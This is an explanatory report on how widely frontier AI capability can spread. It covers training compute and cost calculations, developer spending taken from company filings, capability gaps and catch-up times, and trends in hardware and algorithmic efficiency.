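# How Widely Frontier AI Can Spread: What It Costs to Build Near-Frontier Models, and Whether One Authority Could Govern Every Builder

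## What counts as frontier AI, and what does it mean for it to spread?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are large language models, which are trained on text, images and computer code and can write, solve problems and carry out long tasks with software tools. In late 2026 the strongest come from three American companies, Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (the Gemini models), with other American and several Chinese companies behind them. Building such a system takes a great deal of money and machinery, but abilities that one company reaches first tend to appear elsewhere some time later. Diffusion is the growth in the number of actors who can build, copy or run AI of a given capability. Its speed matters to governments because applying a rule to three companies is a different task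 from applying it to a hundred.

### How a large model is made and used

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets most of them. The developer splits a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the network predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because these all help it predict text.

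Developers measure computing work, or compute, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Pretraining takes approximately six FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases on AI development, the largest training run on public record took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. It produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need around 16,000 years to do that much computing at its peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. Leading developers mostly keep such figures private, so larger runs have probably taken place since.

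A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. The developer first trains it to imitate examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a test suite for code, a known answer for mathematics, or a person or another model for an essay. Much of the compute at this stage goes into generating the attempts. This kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. It loosely links this to reasoning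 models and reinforcement learning. The link is plausible, though the acceleration began five months before the first reasoning model was released to the public.

Inference is the running of a finished model. It takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model of GPT-3's size takes about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. The compute used to pretrain GPT-3 could produce about 900 million such answers. Serving hundreds of millions of users therefore takes a lot of compute, even though each answer takes little. Inference compute also affects capability, because reasoning models do better when they can use more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest and highest effort settings. The model's score on the company's Intelligence Index rose from 35 to 58, and the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.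 Someone who has a strong model but few chips to run it on therefore gets less capability from it than the headline score suggests.

All these uses compete for the same chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a formal model of AI rivalry on this fact. The shares of a laboratory's compute that go to customers, to research on stronger models and to safety research must add up to one. His illustrative laboratory, working at full speed, puts half into stronger models and 5 per cent into safety, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. The research half covers the final training run, which produces the released model, and much more: experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. All of this is called R&D compute.

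### Three meanings of "reaching the frontier"

A frontier model is one at or close to the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A near-frontier model matches what the best systems could do between a few months and about a year earlier. The capability needed to meet either definition rises as the best models improve. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Near-frontier models therefore score within about 14 points of the best model.

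A claim that a company or country "could reach the frontier" may mean that it could match last year's level, which is a fixed target. OpenAI's o3 set a record of 147 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. A developer trying to match it a year later still needed only 147 and could draw on a year of other people's published methods. By then the leaders had moved ahead. Epoch lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, at 155.

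The claim may also mean matching today's best model once. The Chinese company Moonshot AI came close in July 2026, when its Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and ranked third overall. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, in the same weeks, the number of laboratories with a model scoring above 50 rose from two to six.

Keeping pace year after year is the most expensive of the three. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a developer who matches the largest training run once and then holds its compute steady will have a fifth of the leader's compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Better methods partly offset this gap by getting more capability out of each FLOP, but the leaders have better methods too. A company with enough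 resources can also rise quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among laboratories in early September 2026, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai; by mid-November Google was third.

No single model is best at everything. The October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index averages nine tests, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and six different models came first on at least one of them. A model that trails the frontier overall can match it on one kind of task and be far behind on another. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67 per cent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of research tasks, it scored 34 per cent, against 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

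### Four ways to obtain capability

An actor that wants frontier capability can build a model, copy one, download one or rent access to one. Building gives the most control, because the builder has the weights, the training data, the methods and the staff who know why the methods work, and so can also make the next model. But even a builder usually depends on other companies. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A developer that leases chips from one of these five can lose the lease, which would leave it with its trained model but without the means to train a successor.

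Someone can copy a model by stealing its weights or by distilling it. A thief gets the same model, but not the data or know-how used to build it. Distillation means training one's own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which produces an imitation. The original developer cannot take back either kind of copy, but it can hamper further distillation by closing the accounts used to collect outputs.

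Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Whoever downloads one can retrain it, remove its safeguards and keep it, whatever the publisher later decides. But just holding a model of GPT-3's size, about 350 gigabytes at ordinary precision, would have taken at least five of the best chips on sale in 2022. Publishers also decide when, and whether, to release the next set of weights. At the end of October 2026, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of the highest-scoring model in the open-weight category, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 points. The best model that anyone could download scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

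Most people who use frontier AI rent it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, customers use the newest GPT models through ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the models. The weights stay on the supplier's machines, so the supplier can change the price, replace the model, refuse certain requests or shut a customer out. Suppliers can also give different customers different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that want to use the model for work in those fields must apply for Mythos. The supplier's government can also cut off access. Earlier Fable and Mythos models were taken off the market because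 of government directives, as Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how far control has spread. If millions of people rent access from three companies, an authority can reach all of them with an order that binds those companies, but it would have to deal separately with each of a thousand people who had downloaded the weights.

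### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Gan separates three measures of the distance between a leader and a follower, which people often conflate when they discuss who is ahead. The capability gap is the difference between the two on a capability scale at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now.

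Suppose that the leader gains 14 points a year, and that a follower stands 7 points lower and moves at the same speed. The gap is 7 points and the calendar lag six months. Catch-up time would also be six months if the follower owed all its speed to its own research. But let four-fifths of that speed come from what it learns from the leader, and let this part shrink in proportion as the gap closes, since there is less and less left to learn. At the moment the leader stops, the follower is gaining 1.17 points a month, 0.23 from its own research and 0.93 from learning. After six months it is still about 2 points short, and it draws level only after twelve. Gan's formula for this case is

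T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap (7), a the follower's own monthly progress (0.233) and δ the share of the gap that learning closes each month (0.133). The term δG/a is then 4, the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and dividing by 0.133 gives 12.

The six and twelve months in Gan's main scenario come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The large share for learning follows from those two numbers in his model, and nobody has measured it. The distinction between calendar lag and catch-up time holds whatever the true numbers are, and a joint pause shows it best. If leader and follower both stop for two years, the gap in capability stays the same, but the calendar lag grows from six months to thirty because time passes. Yet in Gan's fuller model, where chips keep accumulating during the pause, the time a follower would need to catch up by breaking the agreement falls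 from 12 months to 5.7.

Gaps between models are also hard to measure. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's score a 90 per cent confidence interval from 152.5 to 163. That range equals about nine months of progress at the frontier, so a lag of a few months between two models may be noise. The choice of tests matters as much. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best model in the open-weight category grew from 3 points to 12.

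### Who is at the frontier, and why their number matters

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November 2026. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting and ties with Astra at 62 one step lower.

| Company | Country | Best model listed | Intelligence Index | Date |
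|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 or slightly more | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | November 2026 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | November 2026 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | 50 at most | October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | October 2026 |
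| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 2026 |

SpaceXAI, also American, belongs with the followers; it ranked fourth among laboratories in September, just behind Meta. Alibaba belongs there too, judging by Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max came ninth for front-end web development in the week to 22 November. Arena's general ranking makes the field look much tighter than the Intelligence Index does. Google held the top three places and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd, but their ratings imply that users would prefer the leader's answer to Kimi K3's in only about 56 of 100 comparisons. These votes reflect what people like in everyday use, where an older model is often good enough, and are a poor guide to who can do the hardest work.

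Sorting companies by country is harder than it looks in the table. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, as American in one of its tables and British in another. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is in California. The difference matters in practice to a government that wants to give such a company orders.

Under a single chain of command, every actor able to build frontier AI must obey one authority's orders to build, deploy, restrict or stop. The authority has to find each additional builder, bring it under its orders and monitor it, and one refusal can be enough to defeat an order to stop. If the builders are a few companies in one country, that country's government might command them all, but if they are in rival states, one state has to submit to the other or both have to submit to another authority.

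## What does a frontier developer spend?

Cost is the first limit on how many companies and states can build a frontier model. Published figures range from under $1 billion to almost $900 billion, mostly because they measure different things. Some cover only the final training run, while others cover a year of research, everything a company spends in a year, or everything it has promised to pay its suppliers over the next two decades.

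### The cost of one final run

The cost of a final run depends on four numbers: the FLOP it takes, the peak speed of the chips, their utilisation and the price of an hour on one chip. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Dividing the FLOP by the chips' real speed gives the chip-hours, and the hourly price turns those into money:

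cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at 35 per cent utilisation does 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run would take 397 million chip-hours, or five and a half months on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $794 million.

All of these inputs are uncertain. The FLOP count is an estimate, and the cost is proportional to it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives ranges for the other three, and values within those ranges change the answer a good deal. The table applies some of these values to Grok 4, one change at a time.

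| What changes | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10^15 FLOP a second, 35 per cent, $2) | 397 million | $0.79 billion |
| Price of $1.50 an hour | 397 million | $0.60 billion |
| Price of $3 an hour | 397 million | $1.19 billion |
| Peak speed of 1.5 × 10^15, using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 265 million | $0.53 billion |
| Utilisation of 15 per cent | 926 million | $1.85 billion |
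| Half the FLOP in reinforcement learning, at 10 per cent utilisation | 893 million | $1.79 billion |

The last row matters most for recent models. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does, so a developer that moves compute into this stage pays more per FLOP.

According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026), hourly spot prices for compute have risen by more than 40 per cent since February 2026, and Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer Nvidia chips. That works out at about $11.20 per chip-hour. Each of these chips has roughly 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the price is equivalent to about $4.50 per H100-hour. At that price, a run of Grok 4's size would cost around $1.8 billion.

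Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is lower than the rental calculation, at roughly half a billion dollars. Ownership could account for the difference. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked out what a run costs a developer that owns its hardware. The chips are still there when the run ends, but they are worth less, because newer ones do more work for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assumed that this loss leaves a chip with 72 per cent of its value after a year, and they charged each run for the value lost while it lasted:

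cost per chip-hour ≈ value of the chip at the start × 0.32 / 8,760

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly depreciation rate. If a chip and its share of the server and network are worth $35,000, an hour of its use costs $1.29, and Grok 4's 397 million chip-hours cost $511 million. Electricity adds a few per cent.

But an owner has to buy the chips first. Finishing the same run in under three months would take 200,000 of them, or $7 billion of hardware at that price. Cottier and colleagues found a similar difference for GPT-4, whose hardware cost about $800 million to buy, although the run itself cost only $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. The smaller figure determines whether a model pays for itself, but a newcomer without chips has to raise the larger one or find someone willing to rent to it.

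### How the cost of a run has grown

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models released by the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. When they excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose production costs they had to estimate, growth rose to about threefold a year.

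They calculated that if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the same growth rate implies a cost of about $310 million in July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is well above this, although individual runs vary widely around the trend. A billion-dollar run may already have taken place, but no developer has published one.

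Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff for GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. Without employee equity, the staff portion was 19 to 33 per cent. They based the staff figures on lists of contributors and public pay data, with a median of $330,000 per person a year, so the percentages are rough even for 2023 and a poor guide to spending in 2026.

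They assumed that developing a model, including experiments, takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final training run. That range now looks too low, because later evidence from company accounts points to a much larger multiple.

### Why the final run is the smaller part

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on small models and then on larger ones, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Headline costs, such as the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, exclude these experiments and all other R&D compute used before the final run.

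Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu wanted to know whether this split was unique to OpenAI. They were able to check after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute.

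| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The R&D totals for the two Chinese companies come from their share documents. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from Epoch AI's estimates of each model's FLOP, using the same formula as above. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, since a company pays for compute some months before it releases a model. They assumed that the companies used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, at a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining and a price of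 $1.50 to $3 an hour. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to get a range of results.

The estimated cost of a run varies 4.7-fold between the cheapest and most expensive combinations of price and pretraining utilisation. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, and the second range makes that stage about three times as expensive as the first. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes the research done for Hailuo.

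The comparison has two further problems. First, Z.ai disclosed what it paid outside suppliers for compute but not what it spent on its own research hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. Second, these are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the actual FLOP, because experiments more often leave chips idle while researchers fix failed jobs.

Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of four for final runs to make up most of Z.ai's R&D compute, and by a factor of five for them to make up most of OpenAI's. The main result looks solid: three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the models they released.

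Denain and Wu also used the figures to test whether followers need fewer experiments than the leader. A company at the frontier has to find out which of many plausible methods work. A follower can learn some of the answers from publications, rumours or the leader's products, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute. For every dollar in final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other R&D compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It is weaker still if Hailuo's training is left out, because MiniMax's figure then rises to about $7.20, close to Z.ai's.

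The advantage of following may show up in the amounts spent rather than in the shares. OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai on everything other than final runs, and 41 times as much as MiniMax. But the followers also trained much smaller models, so their lower bills don't prove that they learned anything cheaply. Whether they did depends on how good their models were.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares, gave the public its first detailed accounts of a frontier AI company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It spent $2.38 billion of this, or 27 per cent, on serving customers.

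Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the computing not used for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the research share by subtracting the cost of serving customers and the cost of free access to Claude, which it put at $640 million at most. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives $1.20 billion. On this estimate, spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) cites a similar figure from the Financial Times, with about a quarter of the compute going to paying customers and the rest to research and training. This split is slightly simplified, because the rest also covers free users and Anthropic's own staff, who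 use Claude for ordinary work as well as research.

The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), which reports on the amended prospectus of 2 November, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for July to September, more than in the whole of the first half. Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter and attributed it mainly to $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Even one of the largest buyers in the world pays extra for chips it has not booked well ahead.

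Compute is a little over half of what Anthropic spends. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts its operating expenses for the first nine months at $34.5 billion, of which $18.8 billion went to compute and infrastructure. The rest includes pay for about 5,300 employees, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. The amount spent on researchers isn't public. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

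Anthropic's customers now pay for most of this spending. According to figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), compute took 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent a year later. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand. A newcomer of the same size with no customers would have to raise the full $46 billion a year that Anthropic's expenses now imply. The comparison is less clear for a state, which may want a model for reasons other than revenue.

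The other leading developers reveal less. OpenAI has filed only confidentially for a share sale and has postponed its listing until 2027, so outsiders rely on estimates and announcements. Epoch AI (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than Anthropic's current rate. It is also about seven times what OpenAI spent in 2024, if a quarter of its compute spending that year went to inference, as Dwarkesh Podcast recalls from Epoch AI's earlier work.

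SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, raised $86 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic says it expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips from December 2026. Together with Google's reported $900 million a month, that comes to $48 billion a year, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill at its third-quarter rate. SpaceXAI has made the chips a separate business and can recover part of their cost from rivals with better models.

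### Contracts for future compute

Developers book computing capacity years before they need it. At least three totals for Anthropic's bookings have circulated, and they measure different things. The lowest is $518 billion over a decade, which Reuters reported in September from a confidential draft of the prospectus. About 80 per cent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of how much Anthropic used, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

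The first public version, in October, left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts it described. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, arrived at up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware at $782 billion to $807 billion. These sums mix guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. Either side can end one of the largest contracts, worth up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI's chips, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. By contrast, Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, unless Amazon breaks the contract.

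The third figure comes from Anthropic itself, which put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion in the November amendment. The total includes contracts signed after the end of September, and almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of this before the end of 2030, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Almost all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The total is the best measure of how much Anthropic has committed to spend, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a model, because the money will also pay for serving customers and for many later generations of models.

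Much of the up-front capital comes from outside the developer. Hindustan Times describes a deal called Big Sky, in which a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion and bought chips, which it rents to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. A second deal, announced in October, was worth $63 billion. A developer can therefore reach this scale without owning the hardware, if lenders believe its revenue will cover the rent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could go bankrupt if he misjudged the growth in demand by a year.

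### How fast spending is growing

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both rates exceed the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found for final training runs, but their figure covers an earlier period, and the company totals also include experiments and serving a growing number of customers.

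At this growth rate, Anthropic's spending would soon exceed even the amounts in its contracts. The $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $105 billion a year. Anthropic now spends at a rate close to $40 billion a year, which would pass $105 billion in about eight months at fourfold annual growth. So either the company signs contracts for much more or its spending growth slows. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed the sale of about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough for about a year and a half of compute at the third-quarter rate.

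The suppliers face limits as well. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion in capital investments in the third quarter, 118 per cent more than a year earlier. All but Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build. Adding these sums to the developers' bills would count some of the money twice, because Anthropic's rent helps pay for the servers that Google and Amazon buy.

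Developers' spending can grow faster than the chip supply for some time. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, as Epoch AI argues, so the leading companies can buy a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, their growth will have to slow to the rate at which the industry can build chips and data centres, unless that rate rises. Until then, a follower has to triple or quadruple its budget every year to match the leaders' spending.

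The table compares the four kinds of price. Each row covers more than the one above it, and only the first refers to a single model.

| What the money pays for | Amount | Developer and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final run | $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion; up to $2.8 billion at 15 per cent utilisation and $3 an hour | Grok 4, 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's FLOP estimate |
| A year's R&D compute | About $5 billion | OpenAI, 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate, used by Denain and Wu |
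| A year's R&D compute | About $12 billion or more, including internal use of Claude | Anthropic, at the rate of the first half of 2026 | Twice the half-year estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| A year's total spending | About $46 billion, of which $25 billion is compute | Anthropic, at the rate of January to September 2026 | Company accounts, reported by CNN Chile |
| Multi-year commitments | $895.4 billion, half of it due by the end of 2030 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Company's own total, reported by The Tribune |

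## How fast does it become cheaper to match a given level?

Grok 4's final run cost something like half a billion dollars in 2025, but a developer that only wanted to match Grok 4 two years later would pay much less. Earlier systems followed the same course. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to two causes. Hardware gets better, so a dollar buys more FLOP, and algorithms and data get better, so a given level of performance takes fewer FLOP. The two gains multiply. If a dollar buys h times as many FLOP each year, and the level takes a times fewer, then after t years

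cost = cost today / (h × a)^t

The ImageNet price fell 200-fold in four years, so h × a was about 3.8. For language models, Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall per year.

### Cheaper hardware

The hardware gain is the easier one to measure, because chips have published speeds and prices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracks Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most relevant to training, grew 1.62-fold a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Their release prices grew 1.15-fold a year, doubling every five years. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price shows that computing per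 dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, doubling every two years. Pilz and colleagues cite the same pace for AI chips between 2006 and 2021.

Peak speed somewhat overstates what a buyer gains, because a chip can't compute while it waits for data. Memory size and the rate at which chips can read memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so memory per dollar improved by about 7 per cent a year. The trend is also based on chips' release prices, while many developers rent. For developers who pay spot rents, this year's 40 per cent rise offsets a year of hardware progress.

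### Better algorithms and data

Algorithms have no list prices, so researchers infer their progress from the models themselves. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-ran 15 popular image classifiers and found that the newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the result depends on the accuracy chosen. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with a little more compute, which makes new methods look unimportant. Old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, so new methods then get nearly all the credit.

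Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited N and D, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a 2023 model is treated as larger and trained on more text than a 2013 model with the same N and D. They fitted the growth rates to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about 3-fold a year.

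This figure became the standard one, but it covers only pretraining and is now out of date. It is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives it a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64, recalculated on newer data. The formula also assumes that all developers are equally skilled in any given year. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

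Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of prediction error, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the capability that extra compute buys and b the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe, and they had enough data for only three families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much.

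The weakest part of the estimate is k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. It is based on twelve models from one company, yet it determines how much of the whole industry's progress is attributed to better methods and how much to more compute. A lower k attributes more to methods and so implies a larger yearly saving. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly saving, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. With statistical error included, the saving ranges from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

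### Why catching up can be faster than leading

Both of these estimates measure how much improved methods help a developer at the frontier. A follower needs to know how fast the compute required to reach a given level falls after one company has reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tried to measure this directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. For every fifth point on the index, it picks out the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly reduction in compute.

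The twelve slopes have a median of 16-fold a year. Their weighted average is about 60-fold, using weights the author chose by judgement. Individual slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The largest is for the 45-point level, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but a week is too short for the field to have made an order of magnitude of progress. When the author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another very large model, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

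Most of the slopes also cover short periods, nine months or less at 30 points and above. Only three levels have more than two years of data, and they give 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold. The 9-fold figure, at 20 points, is probably the most reliable, because all three lines start with GPT-4, whose score of 21.5 is just above 20 but far above the other two levels. All three figures are much closer to the median than to 60-fold.

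Catching up should be faster, because a follower knows that the level is possible, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can distil the leader's model. Epoch AI cites the early case of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model BERT for about 3 per cent of its training compute. That saving depends on BERT already existing, and distillation does not help anyone reach a level that no model has reached. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models, while the MIRI study included them. Including them makes more sense for studying diffusion, since followers will use whatever models exist.

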